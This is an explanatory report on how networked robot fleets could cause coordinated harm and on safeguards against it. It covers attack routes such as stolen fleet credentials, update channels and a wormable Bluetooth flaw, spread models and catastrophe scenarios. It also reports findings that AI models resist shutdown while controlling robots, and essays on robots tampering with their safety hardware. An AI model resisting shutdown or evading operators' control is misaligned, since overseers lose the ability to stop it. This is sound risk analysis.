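# Coordinated harm from networked robots: how a fleet could act together and what would prevent it

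## How robot fleets are connected and what coordinated harm means

A robot fleet is a group of robots that share a maker, an operator, a control service or software. The robot vacuum cleaners that connect to one company's app form a fleet, and so do the driverless taxis (robotaxis) that a firm runs in a city. An operator can assign work to a hundred networked machines from one screen. A maker can correct a software fault overnight with an over-the-air update, which is new software sent to the robots through a network. The same links let one fault or intruder affect many machines at once.

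Coordinated harm is damage that several robots do when their actions share a cause, such as a command, a spreading compromise or a common fault. A robot is compromised when its software follows commands from someone without authority over it. Nobody has to intend the damage, and the robots need not communicate with each other. For example, it is coordinated harm if a server fails and a hospital's delivery robots all stop in the corridors, blocking the way to an emergency. Two robots breaking down on the same afternoon from unrelated faults would not count. This report covers humanoids, four-legged robots, household robots and robotaxis, but not robots built as weapons of war.

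### How many robots work among people

Household robots far outnumber the rest. The International Federation of Robotics put 2025 sales of consumer robots at almost 34.2 million in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (September 2026). Robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of the consumer robots sold in 2024, according to the federation's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025). Businesses bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Of these, 117,500 move goods, and the next largest groups guide visitors or clean floors. The federation collected its figures from 238 suppliers and did not scale them up to the whole industry. The figures also cover one year's sales, not the robots now at work. The five million industrial robots in the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* are a separate group, and many of them work behind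 fences.

Counts of humanoids differ, partly because they include different machines. The federation recorded about 7,000 sales in 2025, but counted only robots taller than 140 centimetres. According to CGTN (2026), the market research firm IDC counted about 18,000 that year, including smaller models. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids shipped by the market leader, AgiBot, were full-size. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide totals of 19,100 and more than 22,000, as well as a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives IDC's figure for China in the same period as over 19,000, which implies a little over 24,000 worldwide.

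More than 38,000 humanoid robots were shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to the newest count, which is from Counterpoint Research and reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Three Chinese makers, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH, accounted for about three quarters of third-quarter shipments, so a fault common to one maker's models could affect a large share of all new humanoids. Fleets at single sites are growing too, and AgiBot should have about 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Factory work is still a small part of the market. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

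Robotaxis are far fewer than household robots, but each is a full-size car in traffic. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 4,000 in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as Dimauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). The Texas state register listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 from Waymo on 11 November, but Tesla Mag noted in *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) that a registered car is not necessarily in service. The federation's release gives no separate number for four-legged robots.

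These counts don't show how many robots are online, but the way each type works gives a rough indication. Robotaxis are normally online throughout their service because a central system assigns their trips and remote staff help when they get stuck. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) lists such staff among the requirements for Waymo's expansion. Goods carriers and commercial cleaning robots usually connect at least to an on-site server. Many humanoids and four-legged robots depend on central control systems and on the cloud to report their condition, according to the security firm Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, and many humanoid jobs still need a remote human operator. Household robots vary most. Newer ones tend to connect to an app through the maker's cloud, while simple models clean floors without a network.

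### One command, from operator to motor

Suppose a warehouse supervisor wants a humanoid to carry a crate to the loading bay. The supervisor logs in to an app or web console and enters the order, which goes to a cloud service or a server in the building. A program there, called a fleet manager, picks a robot. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on connected humanoids, describes a fleet manager that assigns tasks based on each robot's abilities, battery level and location. The robots regularly send it short reports of their position, charge and progress.

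The robot's main computer, which receives the order, commonly runs Linux, an operating system also found on most web servers. It also runs the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes messages between the robot's parts. In *SoK*, a review of 89 studies of humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) argue that this ordinary networked software gives humanoids weaknesses that older models of machine security miss. They divide a humanoid into seven layers, from the motors up to the interface with people, and find that security problems cluster where one layer meets the next.

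The order passes from the main computer to a planner. In newer robots this may be a language-model planner, which turns instructions and observations into the robot's next actions, such as walking to a shelf, gripping a crate and walking to the bay. A faster model converts each action into movement. In GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, the part that interprets images and words runs 10 times a second, and the part that generates movement runs 120 times a second. Finally, the motor controller keeps the robot upright and can correct its joints a thousand or more times a second.

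A walking robot cannot depend on a network for the fast corrections that keep it balanced. Nguyen and colleagues describe simulations in which a walking humanoid under fully remote control tolerated a constant delay of only 3 milliseconds. It tolerated 25 milliseconds when the fast corrections ran on the robot and only the slower calculations ran on a server. Designers therefore keep the last part of the control chain on the robot. A distant party can make the robot walk somewhere by sending it a destination or a new program, and the robot's own controller moves its legs. Cutting the connection stops new orders but does not by itself erase an order or program that the robot already holds.

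Many robots depend on the same parts of this chain. A shared control channel is any route by which one party can change the behaviour of many robots, such as a cloud account, an update server or a common key.

| Stage | What many robots may share | What a change there can affect |
|---|---|---|
| App or console | Staff accounts and passwords | Which orders the robots receive |
| Cloud service or fleet manager | The service itself and the keys that robots trust | Orders, schedules, and whether the robots can work at all |
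| Main computer | Linux, ROS and the update server | Almost anything that software governs |
| Planner | One trained model | How robots interpret orders and surroundings |
| Motor controller | One version of its built-in software | How robots move, even without a connection |

The chain is much the same in other machines. A robotaxi passenger orders a trip in an app, a dispatch service picks a car, the car's driving software plans a path, and separate controllers work the steering and brakes. Some robots also have a separate safety controller that enforces limits on motion whatever the main software commands. If it works independently, someone who takes over the main computer still does not control the whole robot.

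### Four routes to joint action

The simplest way to make a fleet act together is a central command. For example, the manager of a shopping centre can press one button at closing time to send every cleaning robot back to its charger. Anyone who gained access to the manager's account could send them somewhere else.

Joint action can also spread from robot to robot. In Nguyen and colleagues' factory example, a humanoid that finds a pallet blocking an aisle notifies the robots whose routes pass that way, and they take another route. Harmful software can spread over similar links. Recorded Future describes a Bluetooth security flaw in several walking robots that is wormable, meaning that one compromised robot can compromise others without human help. This kind of spread needs no server, so an operator who monitors only the cloud service may miss it.

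A common trigger or fault can affect many robots at once even if they exchange no messages. When a hospital's Wi-Fi fails, delivery robots that rely on it stop wherever they are. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when machines that depend on the same thing fail simultaneously. The stoppage of robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan is an example from public roads. The timing of messages can also produce a shared error. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on exploring robots that all sent their updates at the same moment, so the common map went out of date for every robot at once and several could pick the same place to explore.

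The remaining route to coordinated harm is a shared AI model that makes the same choice in every robot. Suppose a street festival closes a main road and a firm's robotaxis all run one driving model. Each car may choose the same side street, and together they fill it, although no car is faulty and nobody ordered them there. This sameness is a by-product of how fleets learn. In one experiment in the survey, sixteen two-armed robots pooled their experience, and each update sent the full new model to all of them. The shared model succeeded in 95% of attempts on average, but any bad behavior it learned would also have reached all sixteen robots.

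These routes can combine. A faulty update sent by central command may become a common fault that remains inactive in every robot until a particular date or event triggers it. The remedies still differ, because shutting down a server stops its central commands but does not affect a model already running on each robot.

### Five possible causes

An outside intruder has no authority over the robots and must steal it or bypass the checks. According to Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, attackers rarely get in through the robot itself, and stolen passwords, the fleet console, cloud services and the update channel are easier ways in. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET said in the article that an attacker who compromises those systems may influence many devices at once. His statement is a judgement rather than a count of break-ins, and ESET sells protection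 against such attacks. Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major, publicly documented cyberattack had yet targeted humanoids.

An insider or the maker already has legitimate access to the robots, so an employee who can issue updates does not need to exploit a security flaw. A government might also press a maker to use this access. Recorded Future reports that some Chinese-made robots send sensor data to servers in China without the operator's knowledge. This is good evidence of an undisclosed outward connection, but it does not show that anyone has used that connection to send harmful commands.

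A fleet's owner can also misuse it. No one has to compromise the fleet in that case, so a check that an order comes from the rightful account will let it through.

An AI system might also act against its operators, meaning that a planner or fleet manager pursues an aim they did not give it and would have refused. If a planner only misreads an instruction, any resulting harm counts as an accident. There is little direct evidence of AI systems acting against their operators, though Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which self-interested software agents learned to send adversarial messages to other agents.

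Accidents include programming errors, power cuts, bad training data and situations that designers didn't foresee. Stopped robotaxis look the same to a bystander after a hack as after a bug, so finding the cause may take time. The cause still matters for prevention. A digital signature lets a robot check who issued an update, which blocks updates from an intruder who lacks the signing key but not harmful updates from a maker who holds it. Unlike a bug, an intruder can also change tactics when a defence works.

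### Reach, control and joint task

Someone who can read the battery levels of 500 robot vacuum cleaners, or disconnect them from their app, has reached them. To control them, they must also be able to choose what each one does. Getting twenty of them to push a loaded trolley across a room would be a joint physical task, in which separate robots have to coordinate where and when they move, and sometimes how much force they apply.

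Each of these is harder than the one before. A robot can receive a message but reject it because the signature is wrong, or carry it out only within the limits of its safety controller. Different models may need different commands, and people nearby can switch a machine off. A joint task also requires keeping the robots in step. Nguyen and colleagues suggest testing whether one robot can still do its part when the other is taken away. If it can, the robots only need to coordinate, as is mostly the case when ten robotaxis park across a junction, and delays of a second or even minutes may not disrupt the task. If it can't, they are collaborating, and when they hold the same object, such as a heavy beam, they must synchronize to within milliseconds.

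Experiments on joint carrying show that the second kind is hard even for researchers with full access to both machines. In one simulation in the survey, the robot at the back needed to take its next step within about 0.72 seconds to stay stable. It started after about 1.3 seconds, and the robot in front fell. Two small humanoids carrying a stretcher exchanged updates 100 times a second and matched their steps to within about 5 milliseconds, yet they drifted out of position and fell after 15.5 seconds on average. Another pair carried loads of up to half a robot's mass, but only at roughly 2 centimetres a second.

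Getting robots to carry objects together is becoming easier. A more recent method trained a carrying policy on two humanoids and extended it to teams of ten in simulation, with no direct communication between the robots. Its developers also demonstrated it on two full-size robots. An intruder might not have to solve this problem. If an operator's software already makes robots carry loads in pairs, whoever takes over the fleet manager may be able to use that function, at least for the tasks and places it was designed for.

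Being able to reach robots over a network does not prove that someone can control them, and a researcher who hijacks one robot in a demonstration has not shown that a hundred could work together. However, less control does not always mean less harm. Robotaxis that lose service and stop on the road to a hospital can delay an ambulance, even if nobody has taken over the steering.

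## Scenarios of large-scale harm and the objections to them

Some researchers fear much worse than blocked roads. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, argue that an adversary could one day turn a country's own robots against it. They wrote the paper for RAND, an American policy research organization. Their main worry is the combination of robots with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The argument rests on four premises:

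1. Robots multiply. Millions already work in homes, in businesses and on roads, and their number is rising.
2. More of them can do general physical work. The most worrying machines can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and run an advanced AI model on board.
3. They share flaws, so one security weakness may open many robots to the same intruder.
4. Advanced AI can exploit those flaws and direct the robots. An adversary could break into many systems at once, and the robots would carry out instructions without a person steering each one.

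If all four hold, millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. An update changes what a robot does but not what its body can do. A vacuum cleaner would still lack arms, but a humanoid that folds laundry already has the hands and legs for many other jobs. A hijacked robot would also resemble a corrupt employee, already inside the building and familiar to the people there.

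Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think that known security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly. They also note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. They still want governments to start working on rules now, because designs are harder to change once robots are widespread.

The paper sorts the possible harm by who causes it and how severe it is:

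| Actor | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Threats against leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency that combines people, AI and robots | General warfare |
| Organized groups | Threats against opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | No entry |

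The empty cell implies that a lone attacker could not cause a national catastrophe this way. The table has no row for an AI system acting on its own, although the text treats a misaligned AGI as comparable to a hostile state.

In the worked example of a catastrophe, hijacked machines damage a large American port complex while driverless vehicles hold up the emergency services. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Recovery might be slow because people would no longer trust robots, and robots might by then have replaced many of the workers who knew how to make the repairs.

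### Why a scenario has no probability

A scenario like the port attack can show that a path to the harm exists, if each step is possible. It also shows what the attackers would need, which in this case is many capable machines near the port, a way into all of them, a way to coordinate them, and enough time before people regained control. This particular attack fails if any one of these is missing, so engineers can see where a safeguard would help.

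The likelihood of the attack is a separate question. If each of the four premises had an even chance of holding by some date, and they were independent, the chance that all four held would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. But they are probably linked, because better AI would make robots more skilful, help to sell them and help intruders to find flaws. If the four always came true together, the chance would be 50%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how closely the premises are linked, and nobody has measured the chance of each one. Each detail added to a scenario also makes it less likely, even if it makes it more vivid. On the other hand, harm could come about in a way that nobody has described. Vermeer and colleagues discuss possibilities without estimating their probability.

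### Loss of control over the AI

If the AI system directing the robots pursues its own aims, they could cause harm without anyone ordering it. Häon and Stocking (2026), in *The case for physical AI safety*, point out that such a system now has to persuade a person to act for it. They cite a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage an accident that would destroy a truck. The truck never came, and the man went home. The system would not need a willing human if it controlled a capable robot.

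In a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson explain why people might struggle to regain control of a robot fleet. A robot that can use tools could tamper with its own safety hardware. Robots might eventually build and repair other robots, including copies of themselves. Shutting down a fleet could mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes. A permanent network connection to every robot would make an emergency stop faster, but it would also give intruders a way to control the whole fleet. Over time, firms may redesign their buildings around machines and lose the staff who know how to do the work by hand.

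Part of this has experimental support. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, another essay from 2026, cites findings that AI models resist being shut down, even when they control physical robots and have instructions to allow it. Resisting a shutdown in a test is still far from running a fleet against its owners. Robots that reproduce are still only a forecast. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble others of its kind in less than two years, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. *Open questions* rejects the idea that a humanoid will end the world. It says the harm from a single robot's failure is usually local, such as one injury or one crash, but warns that robots running the same model can all fail at the same moment.

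### Seizure of power by whoever commands the fleet

Robots that obey perfectly could also cause harm if the wrong people control them. *Is it ethical to work on general purpose robots*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, describes robots that can learn new physical tasks quickly and build more robots when told to. A small group could make millions of them, arm them and use them to repress a population.

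One commenter there argues that rulers depend on soldiers and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and that general-purpose robots could replace both. The commenter expects today's rich and powerful, rather than outsiders, to use robots this way. Alt and colleagues similarly argue that if machines do the work of soldiers, the number of people who must agree to a coup falls from thousands to a few at the top. They also expect ownership to be concentrated, since a fleet requires factories, suppliers and repair services that only very large firms can afford.

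The most detailed work on this danger concerns governments and armies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, warns that leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and that developers could build secret loyalties into systems such as military robots. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three ways to take power: subverting an existing army, dismantling checks and balances from elected office, and building a private AI-controlled force. Only the last starts with a fleet outside the state, and that fleet is built for fighting. This work therefore gives only indirect support to the fear that someone could seize power with cleaning robots and warehouse humanoids. The economic argument applies more easily to civilian robots, because they can replace workers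 without being armed.

### Are there enough capable robots?

The first two premises are true today, but mostly of different machines. The robots that people buy by the million are vacuum cleaners and other household models. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked Roomba could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and makers still ship only tens of thousands of humanoids. Robotaxis can do serious damage, but there are only thousands of them. The paper's count of robots also includes drones.

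Whether the two groups will merge depends on how fast humanoids spread. Brooks (2026) scorns the industry's forecasts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. One chief executive predicted humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or roughly 13 million homes, and Brooks replies that no technology has ever spread that quickly. Falling prices make rapid adoption more plausible, though a fleet of millions of humanoids is still a projection. According to Hindustan Times, the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400.

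### Weak hands and short battery life

A hijacker would get little use out of a humanoid with the limits Rodney Brooks describes. In the January scorecard, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also wrote that humanoids had batteries that lasted minutes, could not recharge themselves and needed help to get up after a fall. At live demonstrations, he added, a person steered the robot remotely whenever it handled objects. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, and one of his companies sold thousands of them to factories. He now runs a firm that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial stake in the argument.

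The battery claims no longer hold for the newest models. UBTECH says its Walker S3 can work for up to eight hours on a charge and have its batteries changed while running, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). Samsung has a humanoid that changes its own batteries, according to Ubergizmo's *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (2026). Such a robot still needs a supply of charged batteries, so cutting the power to its charger would eventually stop it.

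The objection that robots lack dexterity is harder to judge. In September 2025 Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, objected that companies were training robots on videos of people's hands. A video records movement but not force or touch, and people rely on both when they feel for a key in a bag. A little over a year later, Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands match or surpass human hands in dexterity but remain far less sensitive. The hand maker ROBOTERA (2026) describes tests in which Nvidia's GR00T 2 model controlled two of its five-fingered hands. The robot prepared banana yogurt in 60% of attempts and scooped granola in 80%. In 75% of attempts at another task, it struck a match, lit a lamp and put the match in water.

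People had taught the robot these tasks while wearing a device that recorded the force at their fingertips, which is the kind of data Brooks had said was missing. The result supports his diagnosis but makes his forecast for the next ten years look too pessimistic. But reliability is still poor. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds three times in four will complete ten tasks in a row only about 6% of the time.

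But low reliability hinders an intruder less than an owner. A restaurant can't use a robot that drops one plate in four. An intruder who controls a hundred robots with the same failure rate and wants a single action from each could expect about 75 to succeed.

Remote steering limits a hijacker more, since each robot would need its own human operator unless an AI system could take over that job, which is becoming plausible. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's language model Astra, which was not designed to work with the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and a video feed. Painting with one arm is much easier than walking through a crowded building. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot able to get around just about any American home, with its steps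 and clutter. Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour for a humanoid to clean customers' homes in San Francisco, but the homes of willing customers are an easier test than Brooks's.

Robots need no skill to cause some kinds of harm. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because its motors pump in energy to keep it upright and its metal legs can swing hard when it falls. Larger robots are more dangerous, since a robot twice as large in every dimension has eight times the mass and needs at least eight times the energy to move in the same way. A robot can also cause harm while making its usual movements. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* (2026), a compromised warehouse robot could mislabel goods or send them to the wrong place. Physical limits are therefore a strong objection to scenarios in which robots build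 more robots, but a very weak one to scenarios in which robots fall on people, block a road or mix up medicines.

### Different makes and models

One objection to the third premise is that "millions of robots" are not one fleet. They come from many makers and use different software, accounts and keys, so an intruder who compromises one maker's update server cannot update another's robots.

Robots are becoming less varied in some respects. Three makers sell most of the new humanoids. Robots from different makers may also share an AI model. *Open questions in physical AI safety* describes new models that control several kinds of robot body with one set of weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

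Two companies can run identical model weights, though, without sharing a control channel. If each has its own servers and keys, both fleets might make the same mistake, but no single password would command them both. Vermeer and colleagues assume that a shared flaw could exist but do not measure how common such flaws are, which is a question for the security tests described later. Until someone demonstrates a flaw that can be exploited across makers, it is more reasonable to treat one company's fleet as the largest group an intruder could control. That fleet might be a few thousand robotaxis or humanoids, enough to do serious harm in one city but far too few for a national uprising of machines.

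### People can fight back

People near a misbehaving robot can switch it off, shut a door on it, unplug its charger or walk away. Vermeer and colleagues worry that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them, but every household and workplace with a robot also has someone who could try to stop it.

How long an attack has to last matters more here than the numbers involved. A collision is over before anyone can react, and a blocked road may delay an ambulance even if police clear it within the hour. Repressing a population takes months or years, during which the robots need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and people have time to learn the robots' weaknesses. The prospect of resistance is therefore a good reason to doubt that hijacked household robots could rule permanently, but a poor reason to dismiss a sudden attack.

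The objection would also become weaker if robots took over more of the work. The technicians who keep a fleet running can refuse to work, but not if other robots have replaced them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes the same problem in government, where officials can now refuse or delay an unlawful order. If AI systems replace the officials, nobody may be left to do either. This reply depends on more automation than exists today, and on robots that no longer need human help with maintenance.

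### Easier means, and power already held

Even if such an attack were possible, an attacker might prefer another method. A hostile state already has missiles, spies and ordinary cyberattacks. Häon and Stocking concede that an AI system would certainly find it easier today to get people to act for it than to control a robot. They expect this to change because of the money going into the field. Companies that develop robot models have raised at least $7.9 billion, and those that focus on humanoids have raised at least another $10.8 billion. A commenter on *Is it ethical to work on general purpose robots* thinks military drones and four-legged robots are the greater danger, and asks whether the argument would also apply to any technology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

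Robots do give some attackers a new advantage. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a criminal who acts through someone else's robot is less likely to be injured or identified. This matters most to individuals and small groups, who have few other ways to use force from a distance. States gain less because they have many alternatives, although robots already inside homes and workplaces could act discreetly in places where a state's other weapons could not. The objection is therefore strongest for the top row of the table, which contains the most catastrophic outcomes.

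A related objection is that anyone who commands millions of robots must already be powerful. A government or company with that many machines has money, factories and political influence, so the robots may be a result of its power rather than the cause. This objection applies well to the seizure-of-power route but not to hacking, since an intruder can take control of a fleet without owning or building the robots.

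Robots could make someone who is already powerful more dangerous. A president or company owner may depend on thousands of people who can strike, resign or disobey. If robots replaced those people, that leader would have fewer reasons to compromise. How much this matters depends on how many essential jobs robots can do without human help. For now, most humanoids are used for performances, data collection or research.

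## Mathematical models of spread and simultaneous failure

The port scenario assumes that one weakness could give an intruder access to many robots. Simple models can estimate how many from how fast a compromise spreads and how many robots share a dependency. Data from working fleets are scarce, so the rates in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### A fleet as a contact graph

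*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of 130 publications, models a spreading compromise much as epidemiologists model a disease. Each robot is a node in a graph, and an edge joins two robots if one could compromise the other, for example because they are within Bluetooth range or on the same network. During each short interval, a compromised robot has a fixed chance of compromising each healthy neighbour, equal to the spread rate multiplied by the length of the interval.

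A healthy robot stays healthy only if it escapes every compromised neighbour. If the chance per neighbour is p and there are k compromised neighbours, the chance that the robot becomes compromised is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10% per minute, a healthy robot with one compromised neighbour has a 10% chance of becoming compromised in the next minute. The chance is 27% with three such neighbours and 65% with ten. The spread therefore speeds up at first, as healthy robots gain more compromised neighbours.

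Sabouri's equation has no term for repair or isolation, so a compromised robot in the model spreads the compromise indefinitely. To account for an operator who disconnects robots, the model must also include how long each robot stays in contact with the others.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of robots that one compromised robot compromises before someone isolates it, when all the others are still healthy. For diseases, *Dynamics of Multi-stage Infections on Networks* calculates it as the rate of transmission multiplied by the average duration of infection. An epidemic can spread if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The equivalent for robots is

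R = new compromises per robot-hour × hours until isolation

Suppose each delivery robot in a large hospital meets four others an hour, and a compromised robot has a 50% chance of compromising each healthy one it meets. A compromised robot then compromises two others an hour on average. If staff isolate each one after 10 minutes, the average number it compromises, R, is 2 × 1/6, or about 0.33. The expected total, including the first robot, is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on, which equals 1/(1 − R), or about 1.5 robots.

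If isolation takes an hour, R is 2 and the outbreak can grow until healthy robots become scarce. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, give the standard equation for A, the share of a large population that an established epidemic eventually infects:

A = 1 − e^(−RA)

The reasoning also applies to robots. If a share A of the fleet becomes compromised and each of those robots makes R successful attempts to compromise others, the average robot receives RA attempts. If the attempts fall at random, a robot escapes them all with probability e^(−RA), which must equal the share that stays uncompromised, 1 − A. When R is 2, A is about 80%.

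| Time until isolation | R | Expected size of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.33 | 1.5 robots |
| 20 minutes | 0.67 | 3 robots |
| 27 minutes | 0.9 | 10 robots |
| 40 minutes | 1.33 | 45% of the fleet, if it takes hold |
| 1 hour | 2 | 80% of the fleet, if it takes hold |
| 2 hours | 4 | 98% of the fleet, if it takes hold |

The threshold in this example is 30 minutes. Halving the delay from two hours to one still leaves most of the fleet compromised, but halving it from 40 minutes to 20 reduces the outbreak from almost half the fleet to about three robots.

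Roberts and colleagues attribute this pattern to "overdetermination". When R is high, a robot that escapes one compromised neighbour will probably be compromised by another, so isolating a single robot makes little difference. By their formula, immediately isolating one newly compromised robot prevents about nine further compromises when R is 0.9, but only 0.7 when R is 2 and less than 0.1 when R is 4. An operator may therefore see almost no benefit from isolating a few robots quickly until the others are isolated quickly too.

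An outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1, because the first robot may not compromise any others. If the number that each robot compromises varies at random around an average of 2, one compromised robot has about an 80% chance of starting a large outbreak. Roberts and colleagues also model diseases in which a few people cause most infections. With the degree of unevenness they use, the chance falls to about 16%. A fleet might follow this second pattern if one robot stood beside a busy charging station and most of the others worked alone. Most intrusions would then die out, but the few that took hold would tend to grow unusually fast at the start.

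### Uneven contacts, repairs and silent intruders

The 80% figure assumes a well-mixed fleet, in which any robot is equally likely to meet any other. In practice, robots that work in the same corridor meet each other repeatedly, and a meeting between two compromised robots causes no further spread, so the total spread is slower than the formula predicts. Spread is faster than predicted if a shared Wi-Fi network lets every robot reach every other at once.

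Research on computers and phones shows that the way devices connect affects how malware spreads. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) cites a finding that the number of infected machines depends directly on the shape of the network. In *Preventing Malware Pandemics in Mobile Devices by Establishing Response-time Bounds* (2016), moving devices are linked only while they are within range of each other, and spread also depends on their speed and the size of the malicious program. *Spatial Firewalls* (2020) models secured zones that block some of the routes between wireless devices. Harmful instructions can also spread between robots without a flaw in the radio software. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) measured how they spread through messages between robots run by language models.

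Roberts and colleagues also assume that everyone is equally susceptible and that nobody catches the disease twice. Neither assumption suits robots very well. If half the robots in the hospital were a different model without the flaw, half of all contacts could not spread the compromise, and R would fall from 2 to 1. A robot can also be compromised again if staff wipe it without repairing the flaw. If staff did this every time and put the robots straight back to work, the simplest model with R = 2 would settle at about half the fleet compromised at any moment, and the outbreak would not end by itself.

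An intruder, unlike a germ, can plan to delay any misbehavior until long after a robot is compromised. The time until isolation includes this delay because it is counted from the compromise. Suppose an intruder's software spreads through the hospital from one robot at 2 new compromises per robot-hour and does nothing else that anyone would notice. In a very large fleet, the expected number of compromised robots would be about 7 after one hour, 55 after two and 400 after three. An operator who can isolate a robot within seconds of its misbehaving may still be hours too late to stop the spread.

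### Proposed targets for containment

Sabouri suggests success criteria for future research on containing a wormable flaw in a robot fleet. In the 30 seconds after the first robot is compromised, the compromise should spread to at most one other robot. The operator should isolate the affected part of the network within 10 seconds of detecting the compromise, and the fleet should detect at least 90% of coordinated attacks. Sabouri writes that current security designs treat each robot separately and have no coordinated way to quarantine several.

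The two time limits may be hard to reconcile. The survey gives a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 successful attempts per second, under favourable conditions, for a demonstrated Bluetooth flaw in walking robots. At the lower rate, a compromised robot that stays connected for 10 seconds has a 63% chance of compromising any given neighbour. With five robots in range, it would compromise about three of them, even if the operator detected the intrusion instantly. Keeping the average to one would require isolating the robot within roughly two seconds, which is too fast for a person to make the decision. The 10-second limit would be enough for a slower flaw or for robots that rarely come near each other.

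### One key for many robots

A central channel reaches every robot in one step, so there is no chain of spread to interrupt. If a fleet of 1,000 receives a harmful update, isolating the first robot that misbehaves does not protect the other 999. Responding quickly still helps if some robots are offline or the intruder has to keep sending commands, but the damage depends mainly on how many robots the channel reaches.

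Dividing N robots into m equal groups, each with its own key, reduces the number exposed by one stolen key from N to N/m. In a fleet of 1,000 robots split into ten groups, one stolen key would expose 100. This protection fails if one employee's account can use all ten keys, because a thief who steals that account can control the whole fleet. Separate keys also don't stop a compromise that spreads directly from robot to robot.

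Dividing a fleet among several keys does not necessarily lower the average number of robots lost. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. With a single key, the operator of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of losing them all, which is an average loss of 10 a year. With ten keys, each controlling a group of 100, the average is still 10. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one group is almost 10%, but the chance of losing all ten in the same year is only 1 in 10^20.

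This exchange is worthwhile when harm rises faster than the number of robots, as it does when cars block roads. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) modelled what would happen if many connected cars stopped at once in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*. Two stopped cars in adjacent lanes block a two-lane road if they are less than about 14 metres apart, because no other car can pass between them. On a one-kilometre road, a randomly placed pair has a 2.8% chance of being that close. Six stopped cars in each lane make 36 such pairs, and the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is about 64%. Halving the number to three cars in each lane leaves nine pairs and lowers the chance to 22%, a fall of almost two thirds.

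Vivek and colleagues applied the same calculation to every street in Manhattan. The street network broke into separate pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. If a maker had built a tenth of the city's vehicles and an intruder disabled all of them during rush hour, the chance of the streets breaking up was over 40%. With two such makers, it was over 95%. If the connected cars were instead divided among 20 separate networks, the chance of the streets breaking up after the loss of one network would be below 10%.

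The road formula closely matched records of real drivers' positions on the road. Nobody could check the city-wide result in the same way, because no attack on that scale had happened. The model is based on the assumption that cars stop in their lanes at random places. Robotaxis would block fewer roads if they pulled over, but could block more in a busy district if they gathered there.

Today's robotaxi fleets are probably too small to disconnect the street network of a place like Manhattan. In the model, more than 95% of street connections stayed open with fewer than about 2,500 disabled vehicles, and Waymo had about 4,000 cars across all its cities in October 2026. A smaller number of disabled vehicles can still seriously disrupt a neighbourhood. In one simulation, 2,500 stopped cars spread across Manhattan happened to block over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central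 Park.

### Failing on the same day

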